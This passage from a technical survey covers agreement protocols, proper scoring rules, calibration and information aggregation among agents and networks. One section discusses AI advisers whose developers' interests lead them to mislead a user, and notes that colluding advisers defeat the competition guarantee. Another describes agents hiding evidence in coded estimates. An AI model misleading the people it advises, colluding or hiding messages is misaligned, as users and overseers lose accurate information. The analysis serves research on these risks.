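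They fix this by shrinking the payments over time, so that an agent who waits is paid less. With this discount, the estimate converges to the pooled one in every equilibrium. The remaining KL divergence falls exponentially, at a rate that depends on how steep the discount is and how strongly the pieces of evidence complement each other. Honest reporting remains the only equilibrium when the evidence is independent given the outcome.

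Real evidence often fits neither example. Chen and colleagues do not cover evidence that is dependent both before and after the outcome is known. Kong and Schoenebeck mention that even a single bit can have features of both examples, so an agent wants to release part of it immediately and hold the rest until the end.

Whether Alice does better by speaking at once or by waiting for Bob also depends on the scoring rule. If the prior probability of the disease is 90%, the second test is worth more than the first under squared error but less in bits, as the last section showed. Waiting is therefore better for Alice under quadratic payments, and speaking at once is better under logarithmic ones.

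Chen and Waggoner found a condition, which they call *strong substitutes*, that covers other scoring rules and other kinds of evidence. Roughly, in equilibrium everyone reveals all their evidence at the first opportunity if and only if the evidence satisfies this condition. But the agents in their model can disclose all their evidence in one turn. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* leaves open what would make agents follow a protocol that lets them state only estimates.

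The economist Michael Ostrovsky asked a less demanding question in *Information aggregation in dynamic markets with strategic traders* (2012). He allowed traders to bluff and delay, and looked for a condition under which the price would still end up right. In his model, the traders' combined evidence determines the value of what they are trading. His condition is that the security is *separable*. A security fails this test if, for some prior,

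- its value is uncertain, and
- every trader expects the same value v, whatever evidence they have received.

If no prior has both properties, the security is separable, and the price converges to the true value in every equilibrium.

The bet on whether two coins differ is not separable, because under the prior in which both coins are fair, every trader expects 1/2 whatever they have seen. A separable example is a bet on whether a safe that needs two keys can be opened, when each trader may hold one of the keys. Suppose every trader expected the same value v. If v were above 0, every trader would have to hold a key, since a trader without one would expect 0, and so the safe would certainly open. If v were 0, the safe would certainly stay shut. In both cases the value would be certain.

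The condition must hold for every prior, not just the traders' initial one, because bluffing and partial disclosure can lead the market to almost any set of beliefs during trading. The 60% coins fail the condition for this reason, although an honest estimate would reveal either coin. While a separable security's value is uncertain, some trader might have evidence that makes it profitable to move the price. The sponsor's total payments are limited, so these opportunities must eventually end. The theorem gives no useful limit on how long this takes, so it is no guarantee for a discussion that must end after ten messages.

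### Agents with a shared aim

Alice and Bob don't need these mechanisms if they want the same thing. Two doctors who care only about treating the patient correctly, for example, gain nothing by hiding a test result from each other. A sponsor can create the same situation by splitting the payments equally between the agents. The total payment depends only on the final estimate, so each agent wants that estimate to be as accurate as possible.

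But agents with a shared aim have a different reason not to report honestly. They can often do better with a code. With two fair coins, for example, they can agree that Alice will say 0.51 if her coin lands heads and 0.49 if it lands tails. Bob then knows how both coins landed and can announce the answer. Under quadratic payments, Alice's false figure costs her 0.0001 on average, but Bob gains the same amount by correcting it, so the code costs them nothing if they share the payments.

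Agents can also send more than one bit, since further decimal places can carry the rest of their evidence. Any such code is allowed in *communication complexity*, the branch of computer science that studies how many bits two parties need to exchange to compute something together. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* notes that, from this point of view, a setting is trivial if agents can reveal everything in one turn.

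Requiring honest estimates therefore restricts cooperative agents as well as selfish ones. In return, agents don't have to agree on a code, which would require them to list the possible evidence in advance and know which parts matter. Anyone listening can also use an honest estimate directly and compare it with the outcome later. An outsider who took a coded "0.51" at face value would learn nothing about the coins and end up with a slightly worse estimate. It is better to exchange the evidence openly, as the last section recommended, than to hide it in a number that others may read as a belief.

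### Advisers with aims of their own

A scoring rule works on agents who want the payment and don't care how others use their estimates, but advisers often do care. A drug company's adviser may want a doctor to prescribe the company's drug, and a small payment for accuracy will not outweigh the profit from a sale.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* studies this problem as a game between a human user, Alice, and several AI advisers whose developers have their own commercial or political interests. Alice has private information and must choose an action. The advisers also have information she needs, and each has its own preferences about what she does.

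1. Each developer commits to a *conversation rule*, which fixes how its adviser will respond to anything Alice might say. Releasing a model with fixed weights is a commitment of this kind.
2. Alice learns the rules and chooses how to question the advisers.
3. She talks to each adviser separately, updates her beliefs and picks the action that looks best to her.

The paper assumes that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, is within ε of Alice's own payoff for every action and outcome, so no single adviser has to share her aims.

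Suppose three drug companies each provide an adviser, and each company's payoff is the patient's benefit plus a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. Whichever of the three drugs the doctor chooses, exactly one company gets the bonus, so the average bonus is always 0.1. The average payoff is then the patient's benefit plus a constant, and ε is zero.

The paper proves that in this situation competition can replace honesty. Suppose that a perfectly aligned adviser could always lead Alice to her best action. Then in every equilibrium, her expected payoff is within 2ε of what she would get from such an adviser. The proof is short:

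1. Imagine that one adviser switches to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. Alice can ignore the others, so she now does at least as well as she would with an aligned adviser.
2. She would take the same actions whichever adviser had switched, because she acts on what she learns and not on who told her.
3. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching. So the switch doesn't raise any adviser's payoff, and it can't raise the weighted average.
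4. The weighted average follows Alice's own payoff to within ε before the switch and ε after it. The switch therefore can't raise her payoff by more than 2ε, and she must already have been that close.

This doesn't require the advisers to be honest at any particular step. If they were all misleading the doctor, at least one company would be losing as a result, so it would do better to tell her the truth.

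The result depends mainly on the assumption about the average, which can fail after a small change to the example. Suppose the best treatment is sometimes no drug. Nobody gets a bonus when the doctor prescribes nothing, so the average bonus is 0 for that option and 0.1 for each drug. The closest constant is 0.05, so ε is also 0.05 and the doctor may lose up to 0.1. All three companies would like her to prescribe something, and competition between them can't remove a bias they share. The same problem arises if one of the drugs has no adviser. The theorem also covers only one adviser switching at a time, so it doesn't protect against advisers who collude.

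It also requires Alice to know every conversation rule and respond to it perfectly. The paper has two results that require less of her. In the first, she reports her honest expectation for each action in every round, as in an agreement protocol, and then chooses an action with a little randomness, favoring those that look better. She still does nearly as well as she would with an aligned adviser, provided that a conversation with such an adviser would give her accurate estimates. A substitutes condition ensures that it would. In the second, she tests all the advisers and then uses only the one that serves her best, so the developers compete to be chosen. This result needs no assumption about how the evidence fits together.

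The paper also tests how plausible the averaging assumption is. A language model with a hand-written prompt played the human and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. Up to 100 "advisers", made by rewording that prompt, judged the same scenarios. The best weighted combination of advisers matched the "human" much better than the best single adviser. Film ratings and real opinion polls gave the same result. The polls are more convincing evidence, because rewordings of one prompt are likely to err in different directions, which favors averaging. None of these comparisons tests whether actual developers would choose informative conversation rules. A small simulation of the game in which Alice picks one adviser comes closer to testing this, and her payoff was always at least as high as the theory predicted.

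### How people respond

The theory of scoring rules assumes that agents want to maximize their average payment and can calculate how to do it. People may not meet either assumption.

Someone who dislikes risk will report a probability that differs from their belief, even under a strictly proper rule. Suppose Alice believes 0.8, the quadratic rule pays 1 minus her squared error, and her utility is the square root of her payment, so each extra unit of money matters less to her than the one before. Her best report is about 0.74, because a lower report raises her payment if the event doesn't happen. Bob can still work out her belief if he knows exactly how cautious she is, but otherwise he will misjudge her evidence.

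Experimenters have tried to solve this with the *binarized scoring rule*, which rewards people with a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of with money. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize should then report honestly, whatever their attitude to risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that the rule fails in practice. People who were given information about the incentives made more false reports than people who were not. When people chose directly among the sets of incentives that the rule offers, without reporting a belief, most did not choose the one that the theory predicts. A sponsor can therefore pay people by a proper rule and still not get honest reports.

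An early experiment put people through something close to the whole procedure. McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and private information*, gave each participant private information and had them act on it. The experimenters then announced a statistic that summarized everyone's actions, and the participants acted again. Perfect Bayesians would have continued until they reached common knowledge with all their information pooled. The theory "roughly" predicted what people did, but they drew conclusions less efficiently than it requires, and they pooled only part of their information. (Anyone who uses the paper's figures should also read the two-page *Correction to McKelvey and Page* (Hanson, 1996), published in the same journal.)

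The participants heard one summary of the whole group instead of each person's report, so the experiment does not exactly test the standard protocol. But it suggests that getting people to reveal something useful is easier than getting them to learn everything they can from what others reveal.

Chen and colleagues cite studies in which prediction markets outside the laboratory gave better forecasts than experts, polls and group discussions. In studies of attempts to manipulate prices, some attempts succeeded, while some markets resisted manipulation well. Most of these markets matched buyers with sellers instead of using Hanson's rule, so they provide little evidence of how often people would exploit the opportunities for bluffing described here.

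## Doing without exact Bayesian calculation and a shared prior

Even honest agents may be unable to follow the standard protocol, because it requires exact Bayesian calculation and a shared prior. Aaronson showed how to avoid the exact calculation, but his method takes an enormous amount of computation. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* removes both requirements for agents who make many similar predictions and learn the outcome each time.

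### Sampling instead of calculating

An agent who can't average over every state can average over a random sample instead. But the listener treats each message as exact. Suppose Alice has to say "high" if her estimate is above 0.5, and the exact value of her estimate is 0.5000001. Unless her sample is enormous, she is almost as likely to say "low" as "high". If she says "low", Bob will rule out every state in which her exact estimate is above 0.5, including the true one.

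In Aaronson's solution, both agents add a little random noise to every estimate before announcing it. For ε = 0.1, the noise is never larger than 0.0025. Suppose it can reach 0.002 in either direction, and sampling has shifted Alice's estimate by 0.00002. The shift then changes the chance that her message falls in any given range by at most one percentage point, so it can hardly mislead Bob. Perfect Bayesians who added the same noise would still (ε, δ)-agree within 2/(δε²) messages, twice the limit for exact estimates.

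The agents need two abilities. They must be able to work out the quantity in question for any given state, and to draw random states from those that either agent would consider possible given any initial evidence. Alice then proceeds as follows:

1. Before the conversation, she draws K states that fit her own evidence. For each of these, she draws K states that Bob would consider possible if it were the true one. For each of those, she draws K states that she herself would consider possible, and so on, with one layer for every message to come.
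2. She averages the quantity over the first layer, adds noise and announces the result.
3. When Bob replies, she goes back to the first layer. For each state in it, she uses the samples underneath to estimate what Bob's figure would have been.
4. She weights each state by how likely the noise was to turn that figure into the message she received. The weighted average is her new estimate.

For example, suppose the noise can reach 0.002 and Alice hears 0.601. She gives full weight to a state in which Bob's figure would have been 0.601, half weight to one in which it would have been 0.600, and no weight to one in which it would have been 0.610. The weight falls steadily to zero because small noise is more likely than large noise. If all noise up to 0.002 were equally likely, the weight would drop suddenly to zero at the limit, and a tiny mistake in step 3 could remove a state.

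Agents who ignore their evidence can also agree, so Aaronson set a stricter test than agreement for whether this works. He imagined a referee with unlimited computing power who sees all the evidence and the whole transcript. Even this referee should be almost unable to tell whether the agents were perfect Bayesians or were only sampling.

The agents can pass this test with a number of samples that doesn't depend on n, the amount of evidence. But the number is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), because there is a layer for every message and each layer has K times as many samples as the one before. For ε = δ = 1/2, which only brings the two estimates within 1/2 of each other half of the time, the bound is more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ steps, a number with over 11,000 digits.

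Aaronson's result shows that the amount of evidence need not make the calculation impossible, but he conceded that the procedure is impractical and expected others to improve it. The procedure takes so much computation mainly because the agents can sample only from the states they considered possible at the start, and few of those fit the messages that follow. Agents who could draw states that already fit the conversation would need far fewer samples.

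### Whether rational people must share a prior

Agents who sample still need a common prior to sample from. Aaronson recounts an argument by the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson that rational people have no good reason to hold different priors. Suppose Alice and Bob seem to have different priors because they had different teachers. Before they met those teachers, they had the same prior, so they differ only in their experiences. The same reasoning applies to every influence except their genes. But if Alice knows that she would hold the opposite opinion with different genes, she has little reason to trust her own.

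Hanson also argued from a "pre-prior", a probability distribution over the priors a person might have had. From that standpoint, Alice has no reason to give her own prior more weight than Bob's.

Aumann defended the common prior as a useful idealization, whether or not it is literally true. Aaronson replied that it isn't useful for explaining disagreement, and gave two main reasons.

One objection to assuming a shared prior concerns identity over time. When five-year-olds listen to a Sunday school teacher, the teaching partly creates their priors rather than updating a prior they already had over all possible religions. It is also unclear why an adult's opinions should have to follow from the prior she had at two months old.

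His other objection is that nothing seems to determine the common prior. Human genes can't, because the prior has to allow for being a five-legged extraterrestrial, and the extraterrestrial would have to allow for being human. Before learning which they were, the two would have no reason to think differently from each other. The same applies to beings in a universe with other physical laws.

A prior might instead come from mathematics. One proposal bases the probability of a sequence of experiences on the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, halving the probability for each extra bit. But that length depends on the programming language. If the shortest program is three bits longer in one language than in another, the same sequence is one-eighth as probable under the first language.

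There is a prior to justify almost any belief, so Aaronson did not conclude that every prior is rational. In reply to the pre-prior argument, he said that Alice can calculate what she would expect under Bob's prior without adopting that expectation.

Cowen and Hanson give people a good reason not to treat their own starting point as evidence. But what fixes the prior matters more for an agreement protocol, because two agents who accept that they should share a prior still can't interpret each other's estimates until they know which prior to use.

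### When the priors are almost the same

Agents whose priors differ only slightly may reach similar estimates. If their estimates are common knowledge, each is still the probability of the event given S (the set of states from the proof of Aumann's theorem), under that agent's own prior. Suppose Alice's and Bob's prior probabilities for each state differ by a factor of at most 1.1. The odds they give the event can then differ by a factor of at most 1.1² = 1.21. If Bob's estimate is 0.50, Alice's must be between 0.45 and 0.55.

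A small difference in percentage points offers less protection against disagreement. Suppose Alice's and Bob's priors differ only on two rare states. Alice gives the first 0.9% and the second 0.1%, while Bob gives the first 0.1% and the second 0.9%. Their priors differ by at most 0.8 percentage points on any event. But if it becomes common knowledge that one of these two states is the true one, Alice gives the first a 90% chance and Bob gives it a 10% chance.

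In general, if the priors never differ by more than η on any event, the final estimates differ by at most η/P(S), where P(S) is either agent's prior probability of S. Here the bound is 0.008/0.01 = 0.8, which is exactly the gap between the estimates. Large disagreements can therefore arise only in situations that both agents thought unlikely.

### Using a track record instead of a prior

Another approach is to judge the agents' estimates by what happens. As Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) point out in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, no two patients have exactly the same history and readings. So nobody can check whether 70% was the right chance of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for one patient. But with the records, we can calculate the share of patients given a 70% chance who developed it. If that share is 70%, and the share matches the forecast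 for every other figure too, the forecasts are *calibrated*.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* uses this idea for a doctor and a machine learning model that discuss a new patient each day. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day goes like this:

1. The model states its estimate, based on its own data.
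2. The doctor replies with an estimate, and they continue to take turns.
3. They stop when the latest two figures are within ε of each other.
4. Both then find out what happened to the patient.

The theory makes no assumption about how the patients on different days are related. It even allows an adversary to choose the outcomes.

Ordinary calibration is too weak for this purpose. If 40% of all patients develop sepsis, a forecaster who says 40% every time is calibrated but says nothing about any particular patient. The opposite extreme is to require the doctor's figures to be right on average after every possible conversation. But if each message can take ten values, there are a million possible six-message conversations, and most would never occur twice.

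The paper's condition lies between the two, because it considers only the two latest estimates. The model is *conversation calibrated* if, for each of its messages after the first, the average outcome is v on the days when the doctor's latest estimate is v′ and the model's new estimate is v. The condition for the doctor is the same with the roles reversed. If estimates can take ten possible values, there are only 100 groups to check for each message.

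### Why calibrated partners agree

Suppose that on 100 days the doctor estimates 0.3 and the model then predicts 0.6. If the model is conversation calibrated, the event happens on 60 of those days.

| | Squared error on the 60 days when it happens | Squared error on the 40 days when it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Model, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The error falls by 0.09, which is exactly the squared gap between 0.3 and 0.6. To see why this always happens, let y be the outcome, which is 1 or 0. On each day,

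(v′ − y)² = (v′ − v)² + 2(v′ − v)(v − y) + (v − y)².

Calibration means that v − y averages zero over the group, so the middle term disappears. The older figure's average error therefore equals the newer figure's average error plus the squared gap.

Without calibration, the newer figure may be no more accurate than the older one. If the event had happened on only 45 of the 100 days, both figures would have had an average error of 0.27. If it had happened on 40, the newer figure would have had the larger average error.

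Roth, in *Task Specific Uncertainty Quantification*, sketches the rest of the proof as a choice between two cases. At each message, either at least half of the remaining conversations end, or the squared error falls substantially. For δ = 0.1, four halvings are enough to leave less than a δ share of the conversations unfinished, and the error can't keep falling forever. The full proof counts both kinds of progress together:

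1. Take any message after the opening one that leaves more than a δ share of all days without agreement.
2. On those days the latest two figures are at least ε apart, so the average squared error over them falls by at least ε².
3. On the other days the error doesn't rise on average. Either the newest figure is at least as accurate as the one before it, or the conversation has already ended and the agreed figure stands.
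4. The average over all days therefore falls by more than δε².
5. This average is at most 1 at the start and can't go below 0, so it can fall by that much fewer than 1/(δε²) times.

On all but a δ share of days, the doctor and the model therefore agree within 1/(δε²) messages after the opening one. Aaronson proved the same limit for perfect Bayesians. The proof also shows that longer conversations improve accuracy. Averaged over all days, the final figures are at least as accurate as either party's first ones. They may still be less accurate than the pooled estimate, as in the example with two fair coins, where the agents are also perfectly calibrated.

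### Turning any model into a calibrated partner

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* gives an algorithm, called Converse, that makes any existing model conversation-calibrated, whatever the doctor does. The model's prediction is the opening message. For every later turn, the algorithm divides the doctor's possible estimates into narrow ranges and runs a separate simple forecaster for each range. If the doctor's first reply is 0.3, the algorithm uses the forecaster for first replies near 0.3. Once the outcome is known, it updates only the forecasters it used that day.

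Each forecaster reports figures from a fixed grid, such as 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02. For each figure, it keeps a running total of the figure minus the outcome, so a negative total means the figure has been too low. It finds two neighboring figures where the lower one has not been too high and the upper one has not been too low, and reports either of them. Once the outcome is known, it updates the total for whichever of the two was closer to the outcome. After T cases, the forecaster's figures would have to change by at most 2√T + 1 in total to be perfectly calibrated, whatever the outcomes were. For 10,000 cases, that is an average change of at most about 0.02.

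The doctor can become calibrated in a similar way, by keeping records. In the earlier example, two independent medical tests are each right 80% of the time, and the prior chance of disease is 50%. The model sees one result and the doctor sees the other. Out of 1,000 patients for whom the model's estimate is 0.80, the doctor's test will typically be positive for 680, of whom 640 have the disease, and negative for 320, of whom 160 have it. By counting these cases, the doctor can learn to reply 0.94 after a positive test and 0.50 after a negative one. These are the same estimates that pooling the two results would give, but the doctor has found them without using a prior or Bayes' rule.

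After its opening message, however, Converse no longer uses the patient's data and bases its reports only on the doctor's latest figure and past outcomes. When a calibrated doctor says 0.94, about 94% of the patients in the matching record will have had the disease, so under stable conditions the algorithm learns to answer 0.94, and the doctor alone has combined the two tests.

A careless doctor can make the algorithm less accurate. If the doctor's replies are random, the disease rate recorded for each reply will be just the overall rate. The algorithm will then move from an informative estimate of 0.80 to the overall rate of 0.50. Converse guarantees only that each of its reports is about as accurate as the doctor's previous one, or better. The conversation as a whole is sure to help only if the doctor is calibrated too.

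Collina and colleagues describe a stricter condition for a partner that keeps using its own data. For each pair of latest figures, the partner must predict the outcomes at least as well as any rule from a chosen set of rules that use that data.

### Several outcomes, or only a choice of action

The two parties may want to predict several quantities at once, such as the probabilities of d different diagnoses. In this version of the protocol, each figure needs to be calibrated only against the other party's previous figure for the same diagnosis. If it had to be calibrated against the previous figures for all d diagnoses jointly, the number of groups would grow exponentially with d. The parties agree when their figures for every diagnosis are within ε of each other.

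With d diagnoses, the limit becomes d/(δε²) messages. A disagreement about even one diagnosis still lowers the total squared error by at least ε², but the total can now start as high as d. If exactly one diagnosis must be right and the opening estimates add up to 1, the total starts at 2 or less, so the limit is 2/(δε²) messages, however many diagnoses there are.

A doctor may prefer not to give numbers. In another version, each party names only the action it thinks best, such as a treatment or a further test. Both judge actions by the same payoff, which lies between 0 and 1. Each party still forecasts the outcomes privately, but its forecasts only have to be right on average within each group of cases that share the same pair of latest recommendations. With five actions, there are 25 groups per message, whatever d is.

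The proof now tracks the average payoff instead of squared error. Suppose the model has recommended antibiotics, and the doctor recommends surgery because it looks better by more than ε. Over all days with this pair of recommendations, the doctor's forecasts are right on average. Expected payoffs depend only on average outcomes, so surgery would have done better by more than ε on average. As long as they disagree this way on more than a δ share of days, each message raises the average payoff by more than δε. The payoff can't exceed 1, so about 1/(δε) messages are enough.

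For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 100 messages instead of 1,000. An ε of 0.1 now means a tenth of the largest possible payoff, so the two limits apply to different kinds of agreement. The number of messages doesn't depend on d, but the number of past cases needed does. When both parties use the paper's algorithm, the number of cases grows with the cube of d and the fifth power of the number of actions.

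This count works if the party that has just spoken objects to the other's choice. For agreement, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* also requires the previous speaker to accept the new action, judged by that speaker's earlier forecast. If only the previous speaker objects, the new message need not improve the payoff by ε, and the published proof does not treat this case separately.

### Recovering the result for a single conversation

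Perfect Bayesians meet these conditions if they know the true prior and each day's case is drawn independently from it. A Bayesian's estimate is the average outcome over all cases with the same evidence and the same conversation so far. A group defined by the two latest figures combines many such situations, all with the same estimate, so its average outcome must equal that estimate, apart from chance variation that becomes negligible over many days. The other party doesn't have to be Bayesian, as long as the Bayesian knows how it chooses its messages.

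This is how *Tractable Agreement Protocols* turns a statement about many days into one about a single conversation:

1. Imagine that two Bayesians with the same correct prior discuss a new case every day, without end. In the long run they are conversation calibrated, so all but a δ share of their conversations are short.
2. They already know the prior, so earlier cases teach them nothing about later ones. Each conversation therefore has the same chance of being short.
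3. That chance must be at least 1 − δ, and it applies to the first conversation as well. They never need to hold the others.

The paper's version of this argument gives a limit of 3/(δε²) messages for a single quantity. The factor of 3 covers the chance that either agent's calibration fails. The same reasoning gives limits for d quantities and for agents who name only actions, which earlier work on Bayesian agreement did not have.

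The prior has to be correct here as well as shared. Two Bayesians with the same wrong prior would expect to agree quickly, but their estimates might not match the actual outcomes, and then the guarantee for repeated cases would not apply to them.

### What the method still requires

Calibration has to be learned from many cases. If both parties use Converse, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* guarantees agreement within 2/(δε²) messages once the number of cases reaches the order of 1/(δ³ε⁶). With the constants in the proof, that is about 14 trillion cases for ε = δ = 0.1. This is a worst-case bound that allows for an adversary, and far fewer cases may be enough in ordinary use. But the method can't help two people who disagree about a single event, such as whether anyone will build a useful quantum computer by 2050.

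The parties must also find out what happened after each conversation. To compare actions, they must be able to work out from the outcome how well every action would have done. In medicine they often can't, because a doctor who prescribes antibiotics doesn't learn what would have happened without them.

Even with enough cases, the guarantee covers only averages, so some patients may be worse off. In the example of 100 days, suppose 50 of the patients are young, with a 30% chance of the event, and 50 are old, with a 90% chance. Using the model's 0.6, which is right for the group as a whole, instead of the doctor's 0.3 lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.24. But 0.3 was exactly right for the young patients, so for them the change raises the error from 0.21 to 0.30. The δ share of days without quick agreement could also be mostly the hardest cases.

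Finally, the doctor has to be conversation calibrated. This is much easier than being a perfect Bayesian, but *Tractable Agreement Protocols* contains proofs and no experiments, so it doesn't show that real doctors would manage it. McKelvey and Page's participants learned less from each other's actions than they could have, which gives some reason for doubt. A hospital could check a doctor by grouping past cases by the two latest figures and comparing the outcomes in each group with the doctor's estimate. The groups would need to be large, since 30 cases aren't enough to reliably distinguish a 50% risk from a 60% risk.

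## Adding more agents and more questions

In a group of three or more, an agent may hear from only some of the others and have to learn about the rest through them. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and want to estimate the average of the three bits. Alice can speak only to Bob, Bob only to Carol, and Carol only to Alice. Their bits are 1, 0 and 1.

| Message | Estimate sent | What the listener learns | Listener's new estimate |
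|---|---|---|---|
| Alice to Bob | 2/3 | Alice's bit is 1 | 1/2 |
| Bob to Carol | 1/2 | Alice's and Bob's bits add up to 1 | 2/3 |
| Carol to Alice | 2/3 | All three bits add up to 2 | 2/3 |
| Alice to Bob | 2/3 | All three bits add up to 2 | 2/3 |

Carol never finds out which of the other two holds the 1, but she doesn't need to. Alice sends Bob the same figure twice, and the second time it is based partly on what she heard from Carol.

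Without the link from Carol to Alice, Carol still works out the right answer, but nobody can tell Bob. His estimate stays 1/6 away from hers, whatever the bits are.

In Aaronson's restatement of a theorem that Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki proved in 1990, agents with a common prior and finitely many possible states send their current estimates along the arrows of a directed graph. The graph must be *strongly connected*, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any agent to any other. The protocol must also be *fair*, meaning that it keeps using every arrow. Under these conditions, all the estimates are equal after finitely many messages, and this is common knowledge.

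The mean squares from the two-agent proof show why. With finitely many states, the agents eventually stop learning from each other's messages. From then on, each listener's mean square exceeds the speaker's by the average squared gap between their estimates. Along a loop of arrows back to the first agent, these increases must add up to zero, so every gap on the loop is zero. In a strongly connected graph, every pair of agents lies on such a loop. Without Carol's link to Alice there is no loop, so the gaps can last.

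### How long a network takes

Aaronson also showed that, for N agents, on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages are enough for every pair to (ε, δ)-agree. Here d is the graph's *diameter*, the number of steps between the two agents who are furthest apart.

His protocol uses two *spanning trees*, which are sets of links that connect all the agents without loops. One tree carries messages from a chosen agent to everyone else, and the other carries messages back. The agents send their current estimates along the first tree, then the second, and repeat. If four agents can talk only to a fifth in the middle, the middle agent reports to each of the four, and then each of them reports back.

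In that example, N = 5 and d = 2, so for ε = δ = 0.1 the formula gives 5 × 2²/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 20,000 messages. The next table shows how this number changes with the layout.

| Layout | Diameter | N = 5 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can talk to everyone | 1 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Everyone talks through one agent | 2 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| One-way ring | N − 1 | 80,000 | 980 million |

These figures show only how the limit grows. The constants in the proof multiply them by up to about 384, which turns 20,000 into nearly 8 million.

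The proof follows the lowest mean square in the group:

1. A listener's mean square never ends up below the speaker's or below its own earlier value. After both trees have carried messages to everyone, the lowest mean square is therefore at least as high as the highest one was before.
2. Suppose two agents still disagree by more than ε with probability δ. A path of at most 2d links joins them through the chosen agent, so some pair of neighbors on the path must have an average squared gap of at least δε²/(4d²).
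3. When one of these neighbors reports to the other, the listener's new estimate must differ noticeably from the speaker's estimate or from the listener's old one. Either way, the listener's mean square ends up at least δε²/(16d²) above the group's lowest.
4. Other messages may have closed the gap before that report. But then one of the two neighbors has already moved, and its own mean square has risen by at least δε²/(64d²).
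5. Within about 6N messages, this gain reaches everyone. The lowest mean square can't exceed 1, which gives the limit.

The d² arises because agents at opposite ends of a long path can disagree widely even if each agent on the path differs only slightly from the next. In that case, no one learns much from any single message.

The guarantee covers each pair separately. For all the agents to be close at the same time, Aaronson suggests replacing δ with δ/N², which for five agents raises the 20,000 to 500,000. Five agents form only ten pairs, though, so δ/10 is enough, which gives 200,000. The exact order of the messages matters little; Aaronson notes that a random order would also work, and that sending messages in parallel would almost certainly save time.

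### One party who is calibrated with everyone

*Conversation calibration*, which replaced the common prior in the last section, also extends to larger groups. The obvious extension requires each party's estimates to be right on average for every combination of the others' latest estimates. With six parties and ten possible estimates, there are 10⁵ combinations of the other five parties' estimates, and a party can reply to each with any of ten estimates, so it would have to check a million groups of cases. Each extra party multiplies that number by ten.

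*Tractable Agreement Protocols* avoids this by having a party check the others one at a time. Each pair of parties needs only 100 groups, so a party who checks all five others needs 500. Only one party has to do this, and the others need to be calibrated only with that party. In a hospital, software could take that role, and each doctor would only have to learn how to respond to the software.

The parties speak in turn, and everyone hears every message. They stop when each party's latest figure is within ε/2 of the distinguished party's, so any two parties' figures are within ε of each other.

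Converse keeps a separate forecaster for each range of the doctor's replies. With five doctors, the software needs a more complicated algorithm, because every case belongs to five overlapping groups, one for each doctor's latest figure, and a single estimate has to work for all of them. The paper uses an existing algorithm that can correct its forecasts for many overlapping groups. The number of cases it needs still grows quickly, on the order of N⁶/(ε¹²δ⁶) for N parties, ignoring logarithms. For five parties and ε = δ = 0.1, that is more than 10²² cases.

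The paper gives a limit of 2N/(δε²) messages, which would mean that the number of messages per party doesn't depend on the size of the group. The proof doesn't seem to establish this limit. If someone disagrees with the distinguished party on more than a δ share of days, one particular party must do so on at least a δ/N share. The distinguished party's average squared error therefore falls by about δε²/(4N) per round. The proof applies this reduction to every message, although a round contains N messages. Applying it once per round gives a limit of about 4N²/(δε²) messages. For five parties and ε = δ = 0.1, that is 100,000 messages instead of 10,000.

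### Networks in which nobody replies

Agents in some networks report only once. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025) studied agents who learn to predict an outcome from data, each seeing only some of the variables. The agents train in order, and earlier agents never receive predictions from later ones. Each agent fits a model to its own variables and the predictions it receives, then passes its own predictions on.

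In their opening example, the outcome y and a variable x₁ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a second variable is x₂ = y − x₁. Someone who saw both variables could predict y perfectly by adding them. Suppose the agent who sees x₁ reports first. Because x₁ is independent of y, this agent always predicts 0. The second agent sees x₂ and hears only zeros, so it can't get its average squared error below 1/2.

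The result here depends on the order in which the agents predict. If the agent with x₂ goes first, it predicts x₂/2. The other agent doubles that prediction, adds x₁ and gets y exactly. In the original order, a reply from the agent with x₁ would also have solved the problem, because that agent could have used the second agent's prediction.

Longer chains can make up for the lack of replies by letting the same variables appear again. Suppose that any K consecutive agents together see all the variables. Kearns and colleagues prove that the last agent's error in a chain of L agents exceeds that of the best linear model by at most an amount proportional to K/√L. For K = 10 and an excess of 0.1, this suggests a chain on the order of 10,000 agents. They also construct cases in which an excess proportional to K/L is unavoidable, which would still require about 100 agents.

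As in the earlier proofs, each change in the predictions lowers the average squared error, so a long enough chain must contain a stretch in which the predictions hardly change. Every variable appears somewhere in that stretch, and none improves the predictions much. For linear models, it follows that no combination of the variables would improve the predictions much either.

That last step explains how the result fits with the false consensus about whether two coins differ. The best linear model in that example also predicts 1/2 every time, so the agents match it without getting any closer to the pooled estimate. Kearns and colleagues extend the result to models such as decision trees and neural networks, but they still compare the last agent with the best sum of separate models, each using one agent's variables, and no such sum can determine whether two coins differ.

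Adding more agents does not help if the chains stay short. For any L, the paper gives a case with L + 1 variables in which a linear rule predicts perfectly. If each agent sees one variable and no chain contains more than L agents, no agent's average squared error can fall below 1/(L + 1). When many agents report directly to one hub, the longest chain has two agents, so the hub's error can stay at 1/3 even if the agents together see every variable. In experiments on two real datasets, accuracy improved quickly along chains, but in trees it was also closely related to how many agents fed into a given agent. The worst case may therefore make depth look more important than it usually is.

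One-way reporting is riskier still if people pass on only their best guess. Suppose people in a line each have a medical test that is right 80% of the time, start from even odds and announce "yes" or "no", following their own test in a tie. If the first two say "yes", the third will say "yes" even after a negative test, because two positives outweigh it. The third answer therefore adds no information, so everyone later in the line says "yes" too. The line settles on the wrong answer about 6% of the time, however long it is. Economists call this *herding*. Announcing exact probabilities would prevent herding, because each test result would still change the probability announced.

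### Averaging with the neighbors

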